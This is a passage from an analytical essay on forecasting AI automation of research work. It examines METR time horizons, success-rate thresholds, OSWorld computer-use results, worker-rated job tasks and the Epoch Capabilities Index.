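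*BRIDGE* takes the first approach. It estimated each task's difficulty purely from which AI models passed it, using results from METR's tasks and four other benchmarks, and then compared difficulty with human time. On METR's tasks, the relationship was close to a straight line on a log scale, with an R² of 0.81, and each unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time. *BRIDGE* then used this line to predict human times for the other benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports, the predictions rose across four bands of human time, from under 15 minutes to over four hours. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, 92% of the predictions were within a factor of two of the fastest human time, but the R² was only 0.45.

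Both Cybench figures can be right if the tasks that AI could solve, the only ones compared, were fairly similar in length. R² measures scatter relative to the range of the data, and METR's tasks range from one second to 30 hours, or nearly 17 doublings. If tasks were spread evenly over that range on a log scale, an R² of 0.81 would leave a scatter with a standard deviation of about 2.3 doublings, or a factor of five. With the same scatter, tasks between one hour and 30 hours would have an R² of only about 0.27. The high R² for the whole suite therefore depends heavily on ten-second tasks being easier for AI models than ten-hour ones. Among the longer tasks that make up most research projects, how long a task takes humans would be a much weaker guide to which tasks AI can do first.

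Moss measured the scatter more directly, using a model in which tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. A sizeable share of tasks were as hard for AI as typical tasks 22 times longer. A factor of 22 is about 4.5 doublings, so at one doubling every four months, such a task would become automatable about 18 months later than a typical task of the same length.

Some of the scatter comes from errors in the human times. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of its researchers' guesses fall within a factor of four. These ranges correspond to standard deviations of about 1.1 doublings for one timed attempt and 1.5 for a guess. Because variances add, the errors would explain less than half of the variance in a scatter of 2.3 doublings if every length were a guess, and less than a quarter if every length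 came from one timed attempt. Most of the scatter therefore probably reflects real differences in difficulty. The errors are a bigger problem for the longest tasks, because nearly all of their lengths are guesses.

The growth rate is less sensitive to these errors than the horizons are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis with uncertain human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's testers were consistently faster or slower than typical professionals. Including the failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. An error that multiplies every length by the same amount shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope, so it moves the dates for individual tasks but not the time between them.

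An error that grows with task length would change the slope of the trend line. ErnestScribbler could not check whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people. If it did, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, and horizons have grown faster than the trend line shows. Kwa and colleagues found a similar error in SWE-bench Verified, where the horizon for 2024 models doubled about every 70 days, compared with 104 days on METR's tasks. The annotators had underestimated how long the easiest bugs took to fix, which made the weaker models' horizons too short and the growth look too fast.

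Nguyen and Fithian's flexible curve gives each AI model an ability score as well as a time horizon. After rescaling, the ability scores were almost identical to METR's time horizons, and closer to them than Nguyen and Fithian's own time horizons were. METR's trend may therefore be a good record of general ability at software tasks, even if task length is a poor description of what a model with that ability can do. Predicting when AI will be able to do a particular research task also requires knowing which tasks a given level of ability makes possible.

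### Predicting individual coding tasks

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, tried to predict which coding tasks an AI system would pass. They tested their predictions on four benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro consist of real bug reports, GSO tasks involve making existing programs faster, and Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks involve working at a command line. They measured accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen pass had received a higher predicted probability of success than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction would score 1.

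| Benchmark | System's average success rate only | With features of the new task | One-factor model fitted to all the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| GSO | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.93 |

The last column uses one ability per AI system and one difficulty per task. Its scores are upper limits because these values were fitted to the same results they predict. A fairer test is to predict results for an untried system. Each AI system here combines a language model with a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. Ge and colleagues estimated an ability for each language model and each scaffold, then added the two to predict results for new combinations. These predictions scored 0.93 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.92 on Terminal-Bench, close to the upper limits.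 Within coding, a single number for ability predicts results very well.

A task's difficulty is much harder to know in advance. For the middle column, Ge and colleagues estimated it from the problem statement, a correct solution, the tests and the surrounding code. This closed only about half of the gap between the first and last columns on SWE-bench Verified, and less on the other benchmarks. When they withheld a whole benchmark and predicted its results from the other three, the best scores were 0.70 for SWE-bench Pro and 0.74 for GSO, compared with upper limits of 0.91. All four benchmarks consist of programming tasks. To predict when AI will be able to interpret a surprising experiment, researchers would have to place a much less familiar kind of task on the same difficulty scale, without a correct solution to examine.

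*BRIDGE* has a related limitation. For MLE-bench, a set of machine learning competitions, and GDPval, a set of tasks from 44 occupations, it infers human time from AI difficulty using the line fitted to METR's tasks. If AI is unusually bad at some kind of work, that offset makes the inferred times too long. The estimated slopes don't depend on this conversion. They were markedly steeper on METR's tasks and SWE-bench than on MLE-bench and GDPval, so success on MLE-bench and GDPval would rise more gradually as ability grows.

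### Success rates above 50%

The extra time a laboratory must wait for higher success rates depends on how the chance of failure grows with the length of a task. If the failure rate is constant throughout a task, as in Ord's model, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, because an AI with an 80% chance of completing one stretch of work has a 0.8³, or 51%, chance of completing three stretches of that length in a row.

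The measured gaps between the 50% and 80% horizons are larger, and they appear to have grown. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a factor of four. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's standard curve gave 12 hours and about 70 minutes, a factor of ten.

The increase may be an artefact of the logistic fit. Occasional failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, which lengthens the 50% horizon and shortens the 80% one. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the model's 50% horizon fell to nine hours and its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. Each was then roughly nine times as long as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. The two horizons also grew at almost the same rate in the 2025 data, with the 50% horizon doubling every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213. If they continue to grow at the same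 rate, a stricter success requirement will delay the automation of each task by the same number of doublings, however long the task is.

The fixed number is uncertain for high success rates, because curves that match in the middle diverge at the ends. Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying survival times, which lets the failure rate change during a task. In these fits the rate fell during a task for every AI model, with a shape parameter of about 0.6, where 1 would mean a constant rate. One possible reason is that AI models can recover from mistakes. When Kwa and colleagues had people classify failed attempts, 12 of GPT-4's 31 failures were repetitions of an action that didn't work, compared with 2 of 32 for o1, a later OpenAI model. Another possible reason is that the tasks differ in difficulty, since averaging over tasks with different constant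 failure rates also produces a rate that seems to fall.

| Curve | 50% horizon divided by 80% horizon | 50% horizon divided by 99% horizon | Months from 50% to 99%, doubling every 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 3 | 69 | 24 |
| Logistic, slope of 0.6 per doubling | 5 | 200 | 31 |
| Weibull, shape of 0.6 | 7 | 1,200 | 41 |

METR found that the Weibull curve predicted results on unseen tasks about as well as its standard logistic curve, so there is little reason in the data to prefer either. Measuring a 99% horizon directly would take many more tasks, and METR notes that they would have to be very short. After an AI can often do a research task, it could be two years, or more than three, before a laboratory can let an AI do it unsupervised.

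An 80% success rate is also ambiguous when tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, because it could refer to a task of typical difficulty or to one picked at random. Suppose an AI succeeds 80% of the time on a typical one-hour task, 99% on an easier one with log-odds three units higher, and 17% on a harder one with log-odds three units lower. Its average across the three is only 65%, because a success rate of 80% can rise by at most 20 points but fall by up to 80. Moss estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at 21 minutes for typical tasks and 0.8 minutes for tasks picked at random, compared with METR's figure of 15 minutes.

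Moss first argued that METR's method gave the horizon for a typical task. People who work on the METR analysis replied that it was closer to the horizon for a random task, because METR fits its curve to all tasks of a given length, both easy and hard. Moss accepted that the original description was wrong, but doubted that METR's number exactly matched either definition. The statistician whose 80% horizons were much longer than Moss's had handled timed tasks separately from tasks whose lengths were guessed, and got about twice METR's figures for recent models.

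A company that plans to hand a whole category of work to AI needs the figure for randomly chosen tasks. Under that definition, the hardest tasks in the category determine when the company can hand the work over.

### What the tasks leave out

METR's tasks come almost entirely from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a program can check. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do eight hours of an experienced employee's work, and expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across other economically valuable tasks.

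One difference is context, the knowledge of a project that its regular staff already have. Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors real problems from METR's own code, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. The AI models' success rates matched what METR's curve predicted from the contractors' times, but were worse than it predicted from the maintainers' times. An hour's work for a laboratory's own engineer may therefore count as 5 to 18 hours on METR's scale, a delay of 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, or 9 to 17 months. An equal delay for every research task would leave the window unchanged, but the delays probably differ, because speeding up a piece of code requires less knowledge of a project's history than deciding what the project should try next.

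Real work is also messier than the test tasks. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 features that make work messy, such as scarce resources, unfamiliar situations or the need to coordinate in real time. The average task had 3.2 of these features, and none had more than eight. Each extra feature lowered the average success rate by about eight percentage points from what the task's length predicted. On tasks shorter than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between early 2023 and early 2025, for tidy and messy tasks alike. Messiness thus made tasks harder for AI without slowing its progress on them.

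By the same ratings, writing a good research paper would have 9 to 15 of the features. Extending the line that far would lower predicted success by another 47 to 96 percentage points. That drop is too large to take literally, but it shows how far the measured tasks are from a research scientist's work.

Automatic scoring makes AI look more capable than it would to a colleague who had to use its work. METR found that AI's success rate dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of running a scoring program. Automation dates based on the time horizons are therefore too early for any research task where passing the tests isn't enough.

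Some of Kinniment and colleagues' new tasks depend on judgement. In one, AI models designed new evaluations of AI, which is close to METR's own research work. METR's researchers rated the designs and, according to Newsroom America, found none of them useful. In another, the models graded philosophical arguments and did less well than people. Models that can finish a week of well-specified programming therefore still fail at a research task that has no automatic check. This is consistent with an offset, but its size is unknown, because models could score zero whether they were two doublings or ten doublings short of the required standard.

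## Evidence from other kinds of work

A low score gives some estimate of how far behind AI is, which a score of zero does not, and later scores on similar tasks show whether the gap is closing. In July 2025 METR estimated time horizons on nine benchmarks, from mathematics contests to self-driving cars. Those estimates are long out of date, but they imply a forecast that can be tested against results from 2026.

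### Time horizons from published scores

METR relied almost entirely on existing results. For each benchmark, it needed published scores for many leading models and some estimate of how long the tasks take people. Where scores were available for individual tasks, or for easy, medium and hard groups, METR fitted both the horizon and the slope of the logistic curve. Where only an overall percentage was available, METR couldn't determine both, so it assumed a slope of 0.6, the average for its own tasks. It then found the horizon at which the curve would predict that percentage.

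One example is OSWorld, a benchmark of small jobs on a desktop computer, where the AI sees screenshots and controls the mouse and keyboard. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* (Ho, 2025) gives a median human time of 112 seconds and a best AI score of 42.5% in May 2025. People fail about 28% of the tasks, and METR lengthens the human times to allow for this, which makes the typical task 155 seconds long. A score of 42.5% means log-odds of −0.3. At 0.6 per doubling of task length, the horizon is half a doubling shorter than the typical task, or a little under two minutes.

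When METR tested the shortcut on its own tasks, the horizons were within a factor of two of those from the full method, and usually within 25%. The human times are less reliable. For one set of mathematics problems, Thomas Kwa of METR timed himself on 28 questions and got 24 right. For LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, he used rough times he remembered from practising for job interviews.

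### Offsets and growth rates

AI had time horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes in mathematics, graduate-level science questions and coding. That range spans only two doublings, or eight months of progress if horizons double every four months. Because these subjects are quite different, this is good evidence that AI can reach a similar level across a range of intellectual work at about the same time.

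The time horizons in this group may not stay level with each other, because their doubling times ranged from two months to six. Starting from 100 minutes, a horizon that doubles every two months reaches a working month in 13 months, while one that doubles every six months takes 40. But some of this variation comes from METR's method. If METR assumes a slope of 0.6 when the true slope is 1.2, each real doubling looks like two. METR found this kind of error on LiveCodeBench, where the measured slope is much steeper than 0.6 and assuming 0.6 made growth look too fast.

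Computer use was the clear case of a lag. Horizons grew at a similar rate, but on OSWorld and on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks in a web browser, they were 40 to 100 times shorter, which put them about two years behind.

The time horizon grew more slowly in self-driving than in software. METR counted an hour of driving without the driver taking over as success on an hour-long task, and estimated the horizon for Tesla's system from drivers' reports. It grew by about 0.6 doublings a year, compared with three a year for software tasks at the four-month pace. At these rates, an eightfold increase would take one year in software and five in driving, so the lag would keep growing. But Tesla may be a poor guide even to driving. METR thinks that Waymo, a rival, is probably far ahead, and Tesla's drivers may use the system only where they expect it to work well.

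METR could not estimate a meaningful horizon for questions about videos. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes long and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes, so the log-odds of a correct answer fell by only about 0.15 with each doubling of video length. METR suspects that a question about a long video takes no more steps to answer than one about a short video. On another benchmark, which records how much of each video is relevant, the length of the relevant part made no clear difference. In freelance programming, the price of a job did not significantly predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it.

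Nine benchmarks are a small and probably favourable sample. METR notes that people tend to build benchmarks in areas where they expect progress soon, and that tasks that are easy to run and score are also easy to train on. Computers surpassed the best humans at chess in 1997 but not at Go until 2016, which shows how long the gap between two tasks can be. Few people in 1997 would have predicted a nineteen-year gap by comparing the games, although the programs were specialised, so they are weak evidence about what a general model would do.

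### Did computer use catch up?

OSWorld and WebArena were METR's only examples of work with very short time horizons, so METR could not tell whether AI performance on such work would catch up, stagnate or stay a fixed distance behind. In a comment on Ho's essay, Kwa predicted that work closer to real economic output would be harder for AI by a constant factor, and that performance on it would improve at similar rates. Ho expected faster progress on OSWorld, with scores above 85% by the end of 2025.

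The table converts Kwa's prediction into scores, starting from 42.5% in May 2025. It assumes a slope of 0.6, a horizon that doubles every four months, and tasks that are all the typical length for their benchmark.

| Month in 2026 | Benchmark | Predicted score | Leading model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | OSWorld-Verified | 77% | 75% |
| June | OSWorld 2.0 | 19% | 21% |
| August | OSWorld-Verified | 88% | 86% |
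| September | OSWorld 2.0 | 26% | 32% |

OSWorld-Verified is a version of the original benchmark in which its developer, XLANG Lab, fixed more than 300 problems, so scores on the two versions are not strictly comparable. According to Steel.dev, a site that tracks results, the best early model scored 12.24% on the original and people scored 72.36%. In March 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 became the first model to beat the human score. R&D World (2026) lists five leading models between 78.7% and 85.4% in June, and Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% in August. Ho's forecast was about half a year too early.

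The second benchmark is much harder. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) describes 108 tasks with a median human time of about 1.6 hours. In one, the AI has to find receipts in several applications and file an expense claim, and an email that changes the claim arrives while it works. The AI completes a task only if it passes every check, with an average of 27 checks per task. Claude Opus 4.8 did best in June, completing 20.6% of the tasks. Later results on Steel.dev include 31.4% for Claude Opus 5 and 32.0% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. Claude Fable 5.1 reached 41.7%, but Anthropic had modified the tasks and the grading.

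At a slope of 0.6, these scores imply a computer-use horizon of about 20 minutes in June 2026 and 40 minutes by September, up from two minutes in May 2025. METR's estimate for software was at least 16 hours by May 2026, so software's horizon was still roughly 50 times as long. Computer use improved at the expected pace, but its September horizon was close to what software had reached in early 2025, a lag of one and a half to two years.

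The predictions fit better than we should expect from these data, since the two benchmarks measure human time differently and the slope is an assumption. But the test does narrow down the growth rate, because a doubling time of six months would have predicted 11% on OSWorld 2.0 in June, and one of three months 30%. Scores also depend on how many steps the AI may take. In Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026), which gives credit for partly finished tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 scores 20.3% with a limit of 150 steps and 49.1% with a limit of 500.

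The lag stayed about the same, but its apparent cause changed. In the original OSWorld, more than 75% of the failures examined involved inaccurate mouse clicks. People who had blamed poor software tools for such failures were largely right. On *OSWORLD 2.0*, models rarely fail at basic screen control, but they forget constraints, miss information that arrives during the task, and guess when they should ask the user. They also spend less than 7% of their effort recovering from errors and repairing them.

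AI research may not show an offset this large, because people do most of it by writing code and typing commands. Models can also avoid using the screen in office work. On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and direct connections to other programs. But losing track of a long task would be just as damaging in AI research, where someone monitoring a training run also has to notice new information and change plans in response.

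### Crashing waves and rising tides

The comparisons so far use driving records or tasks with answers that a program can check. Mertens and colleagues instead asked workers to judge AI's answers, and found a much weaker relationship between task length and success. They started with a US government database of the tasks in each occupation, and used GPT-4 to select those where AI might save at least 10% of the time. GPT-5 then wrote specific examples of these tasks, each about 150 words long and including all the necessary information. They tested 41 AI models released between June 2023 and August 2025, which answered in at most 700 words.

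Workers with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9 without being told that AI had written them. A rating of 7 meant a manager would accept the work without edits. In the July 2026 version of the study, workers gave 60,845 ratings, covering 6,648 tasks. They rated 60% of the answers 7 or higher and judged 27% to be better than an average worker's.

A task ten times as long had log-odds of success only 0.27 lower. That is a drop of 0.08 per doubling of task length, compared with METR's 0.6. If an answer has a 60% chance of acceptance, the chance for a task ten times as long is less than seven percentage points lower.

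Mertens and colleagues call the pattern with a steep curve a "crashing wave" and the one with a flat curve a "rising tide". With a steep curve, AI at any given time succeeds at nearly all short tasks and fails at nearly all long ones. The success rate changes quickly only for tasks in a narrow range of lengths in between, and that range moves towards longer tasks as AI improves. With a flat curve, the success rate rises gradually for short and long tasks alike.

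In their data, leading models' success rate on 90-minute tasks rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. The curves of success against task length had almost the same slope for older and newer models, so success had improved by a similar amount in log-odds at every task length. It also improved by similar amounts in most groups of occupations. A one-factor model predicts this pattern when one ability rises and the differences in difficulty between tasks stay fixed. Larger models fit the pattern slightly less well, because their advantage over smaller ones was greatest on short tasks.

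### What flat curves mean for the window

For leading models alone, Mertens and colleagues estimated a slope of about 0.09 per doubling and a gain of 0.41 in log-odds per year, slightly faster than the 0.36 per year implied by the slope for all 41 models. The next table compares these estimates with METR's slope and a four-month doubling time.

| | Timed software tasks | Job tasks rated by workers |
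|---|---|---|
| Gain in log-odds per year | 1.8 | 0.41 |
| Time for one task to go from 10% to 90% success | 2.4 years | 10.7 years |
| Success on month-long tasks when hour-long tasks reach 90% | 10% | 82% |
| Delay between hour-long and month-long tasks | 30 months | 20 months |
| Extra delay if a task needs 99% instead of 80% | 21 months | 7.8 years |

(The month-long job tasks are an extrapolation, since 99% of the tasks in the study took less than about five days.)

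When the curves are flat, tasks improve together but slowly. Differences in length alone cause a delay of 20 months, which is shorter than for software because the horizon for job tasks doubles every 2.7 months. But log-odds rise so slowly that any other difference between tasks causes a long delay. If a laboratory could accept 80% success on some research tasks but needed 99% on others, the window would be nearly eight years long, even if all the tasks were equally difficult.

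Higher standards of quality have the same effect. While 60% of answers were acceptable, 27% were better than an average worker's. That gap is 1.4 in log-odds, or about three and a half years of progress at the measured pace. A company that wants AI to choose its research directions would presumably want choices that are better than minimally acceptable.

The averages for different occupations give more support to a narrow window. Success was 55.6% for computing and mathematics, 55.1% for engineering, 54.8% for science and 56.0% for management. The gap between the highest and lowest of these equals less than two months of progress. Law, at 49.8%, was only about seven months behind computing. In this kind of test, the subject of the work made little difference to how soon AI could do it.

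Steep curves have the opposite effect. AI goes from mostly failing to mostly succeeding at each software task in two and a half years or less, but this improvement starts later for long tasks. When AI first reaches 90% success on hour-long tasks, it still fails nine out of ten month-long ones. An observer who saw only the short tasks would think automation was nearly complete. With flat curves, an observer would see respectable results on all tasks and could easily underestimate how long AI would take to become reliable.

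### Why the two studies disagree

Part of the gap comes from how the researchers fitted the curves. Mertens and colleagues analysed METR's data and got a slope of 1.08 per tenfold increase in length, or 0.33 per doubling. METR's average of 0.6 comes from fitting a separate curve to each model, and a single curve combining strong and weak models would be flatter. A fourfold difference remains, and fitting each model separately in the job study did not produce systematically steeper curves.

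Very short tasks explain little of the steep slope in METR's suite. AI almost always succeeds on tasks that take only seconds, but leaving out the shortest ones reduced the slope only from 1.08 to 0.99. Subject matter doesn't explain much either. If software were unusual, job tasks in computing and mathematics should also have had a steep slope, but theirs was 0.29 per tenfold increase in task length, close to the overall average.

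Errors in the workers' estimates of task length would flatten the curve, but the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference. METR's researchers are typically wrong by a factor of about two when they guess task lengths, so these errors probably explain only part of the difference.

Subjective ratings could also flatten the slope. Suppose workers misjudge 20% of answers at random, accepting bad ones and rejecting good ones equally often. True success rates of 90% and 10% would then appear as 74% and 26%, and the slope would fall by about half. To bring METR's slope down to 0.08, workers would have to be wrong about 41% of the time, when guessing would make them wrong 50% of the time. Fewer errors could have the same effect if they were more common on longer tasks. A worker can easily spot a bad email, but may not notice that the plan for a three-week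 project would fail in the second week.

The most convincing explanation is that the longer job tasks did not require much more work from the AI. Each prompt had to contain everything needed in about 150 words, and GPT-5 rejected examples that AI couldn't complete as text. A person might spend most of a 20-hour task finding documents, talking to colleagues and correcting early mistakes. In the study, AI skipped nearly all of this and wrote about a page of text. The selection also removed many of the long tasks AI was most likely to fail. Mertens and colleagues note that the 700-word limit should have hurt AI's performance most on long tasks, making the curve steeper, but it may not have if workers lowered their expectations to suit a short answer.

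OSWorld 2.0 supports this explanation, because many of its tasks are ordinary office work in which the AI has to find the information itself. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks under 45 minutes and none of those over 163 minutes. If the short tasks typically took half an hour and the long ones three hours, the flat slope would predict about 18% on the long tasks, and METR's slope about 6%. Strict marking probably contributes to the failures on long tasks, since partial scores there stayed high. A worker who accepts a useful draft with a small mistake marks more generously than a program that requires all 27 checks to pass.

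In *How will AI automation hit*, Murray quotes Mertens's warning against treating the success rates as the share of work that AI could take over. Murray adds that the information AI needs may be incomplete or hard to bring together in practice. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, although two lead its index of general capability. The models were much newer than any in the job study, where workers accepted 60% of the answers.

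AI research probably includes tasks of both kinds. Keeping an experiment running for a week involves many steps that depend on one another, and an early mistake can ruin the rest, so AI's success rate should fall steeply as such tasks get longer. Commenting on a research proposal is more like the job tasks if someone has already gathered the relevant results. AI may do it passably for both large and small projects years before its comments are reliable enough to act on. At the pace measured up to 2025, going from 70% to 95% success would take about five years. If choosing the next experiment is also like the job tasks, when AI automates it depends less on how long the choice takes a person than on how often a laboratory can tolerate a bad choice.

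## Correlations between benchmarks and single-number indices

Timed tasks and rated office work test the one-factor idea within a few kinds of activity. Published benchmarks cover a much wider range, including mathematics, science, coding, abstract puzzles and questions about images.

### How similarly benchmarks rank models

Epoch AI calculated the correlation between every pair of 17 benchmarks, chosen so that at least five models had taken both tests in each pair. (The count of 17 is from Epoch AI's summary, but its description of the analysis gives 15.) Epoch AI used rank correlations, which depend only on the order of the models, because scores bunch together near 0% and 100%. A rank correlation is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

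The median correlation was 0.73. Epoch AI also sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median was 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. If abilities roughly follow a bell curve, two benchmarks in the same category should rank two models in the same order around 80% of the time, and two in different categories around 75%, compared with 50% by chance.

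The subject of a test therefore makes surprisingly little difference. If mathematical and coding ability were largely separate, the correlation between benchmarks in different categories should be much lower. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the pattern to the positive correlations among human intelligence tests. Psychologists call this a positive manifold, and arguments that a general factor exists usually start from it.

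Any one of the correlations could be badly wrong. If only five models have scores on both of two unrelated benchmarks, the benchmarks will still show a correlation of 0.7 or more about one time in eight. Chance is unlikely to explain the median correlation across more than a hundred pairs, but the choice of models could explain it.

### Models released years apart

Newer models are better than older ones at almost everything, so a comparison that includes both will show a high correlation between nearly any two tests, even if the skills they measure are unrelated among models of the same age. In this invented example, three models come out in each of three years.

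| Year | Models | Scores on test 1 | Scores on test 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | A, B, C | 10%, 15%, 20% | 20%, 15%, 10% |
| 2024 | D, E, F | 45%, 50%, 55% | 55%, 50%, 45% |
| 2026 | G, H, I | 80%, 85%, 90% | 90%, 85%, 80% |

Within each year, the models' ranking on one test is the reverse of their ranking on the other, so the rank correlation is −1. Across all nine models it is 0.80, higher than Epoch AI's median correlation. Similarly, in a group of children aged five to fifteen, those with bigger feet know more words because they are older.

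Epoch AI warns about this effect in its own data. METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any benchmark would rank models that far apart in the same order. Fiction.liveBench, a test of understanding long stories, includes only models released since December 2024, so its ranking can more easily differ from those of other benchmarks.

The shared rise in benchmark scores over time still matters for automation because it shows that developers have improved many skills in the same years. But the rise could come from one underlying ability or from separate work on each skill. If the work was separate, a skill that no benchmark measures might not have improved. A correlation that remains after adjusting for release date is better evidence that progress extends to untested research tasks.

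### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Because benchmark scores are correlated, Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single score. The index uses the method of Ho and colleagues, who fitted the logistic formula, with one ability value for each model, to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

Only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs have scores, and a model from 2020 may have no benchmark in common with one from 2025. The method connects them through the models in between. Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy benchmark, a later model scores 88% on the easy benchmark and 27% on a hard one, and the newest model scores 73% on the hard one. If both benchmarks have a slope of 1, the later model is two units above the old one, because its log-odds on the easy benchmark are 2 instead of 0. The newest model is two units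 above the later one, because its log-odds on the hard benchmark are 1 instead of −1, so it is four units above the old model.

The links are less consistent in real data, so a computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the actual ones. Ho and colleagues left out models with three or fewer scores and set the zero of the scale at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning. That left about 250 numbers to estimate from the 1,324 scores.

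The estimated ability of the leading models rose fairly steadily, by 0.55 units a year, even though the calculation did not use release dates. The public index rescales these estimates so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. GPT-5.4 Pro, released seven months after GPT-5, scores 158.6 on Epoch AI's list of leading models.

Unlike a correlation, the index measures the offset between benchmarks, because it places benchmarks and models on the same scale. If two benchmarks have the same slope but differ in difficulty by 1.1 units, the leading models will reach a given score on the easier one two years before the harder one. But the difficulty estimates are least accurate for the hardest benchmarks. When every model scores close to zero, the data come from the flat end of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think the method probably overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks.

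### How much one number explains

Ho and colleagues tested how well the simplest description of a model, a single number, accounts for benchmark scores, though they don't believe that one number fully describes a model. For benchmarks with more than 25 scores, it accounted for 71% of the variation between models on average (R² = 0.71), and for those with more than 40 scores, 81%.

An R² of 0.71 still leaves sizeable errors. If scores on a benchmark have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, predictions would typically be off by about 11 points. Predictions for a new benchmark would probably be worse, because Ho and colleagues calculated the R² on the same scores they used to fit the formula. The models also span several years, and the general rise in scores over that time makes the fit look better than it would among models of the same age.

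Some of the prediction errors differ by developer. On SWE-bench Verified, the set of real bug reports, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower than predicted and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates more on code and Google DeepMind more on images. The pattern suggests that developers can raise one skill somewhat independently of the rest.

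Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and warns that a specialised model can have a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field. If a model with an ECI of 155 scores 160 on the mathematics index, it does as well at mathematics as a typical model with an ECI of 160. At the pace of progress between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 Pro, a five-point gain takes about four months. Epoch AI sets each specialised index to the same overall level as the ECI, so the indices can show that one model is unusually good at mathematics, but not that AI in general is further along in mathematics than in software.

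### The index and time horizons

The ECI also predicts METR's time horizons fairly well. Ho and colleagues took about 60% of the models that had both measurements, fitted a straight line between ability and the logarithm of the time horizon, and tested it on the rest, getting an R² of 0.85. Single benchmarks mostly did worse, with a median of 0.62 across the 18 that had enough data. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, reached 0.75. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, reached 0.97, but with only about ten models.

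SWE-bench Verified predicted time horizons less accurately than guessing the average would have, even though METR's tasks are mostly software. The samples were small, but an average over many subjects seems to have predicted software ability better than one software test did. A general capability would produce this result, because averaging cancels out much of what is specific to each benchmark. The shared rise over time probably also accounts for some of the 0.85.

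When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, going from hour-long to month-long tasks takes 7.4 doublings, or 37 points, which is nearly twice the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. GPT-5.4 Pro scores 8.6 points higher than GPT-5, a gain of 1.7 doublings in seven months. That is about one doubling every four months, which matches METR's trend.

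On a graph, the ECI rises in a roughly straight line, while the time horizon curves steeply upwards. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that these are essentially the same picture with different vertical scales, and that neither scale measures capability itself. The equal steps in the ECI come from the logistic curve, which treats a rise from 27% to 50% on a benchmark as the same gain as a rise from 50% to 73%. Other curves can fit the data about as well.

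The choice of scale affects forecasts, but not the dates when AI passed earlier tasks. A trend that is straight on one scale bends on another, so the predicted date for a task harder than any yet measured depends on the scale on which the forecaster expects the trend to stay straight.

The essay also points out that people design and choose benchmarks to separate current models from slightly better ones. Few researchers would keep running a test if every model scored zero on it for years. The benchmarks in use therefore probably vary less in difficulty than research tasks do, so the index could give the false impression that everything becomes possible at about the same time.

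### Adding people to the scale

The ECI compares AI models with one another. A laboratory deciding whether to give a task to AI needs to compare AI with the people who do the task now, and it cannot infer those people's performance from AI models' scores alone.

Suppose two tests both have a difficulty of zero and a slope of 1, so every model gets the same score on both and the scores correlate perfectly. But people score 95% on the first test and 15% on the second. To match them, a model needs an ability of 2.9 on the first and only −1.7 on the second. If ability rises by one unit a year, AI will match people on the second test nearly five years before it does on the first, and we couldn't detect this gap from the models' scores alone.

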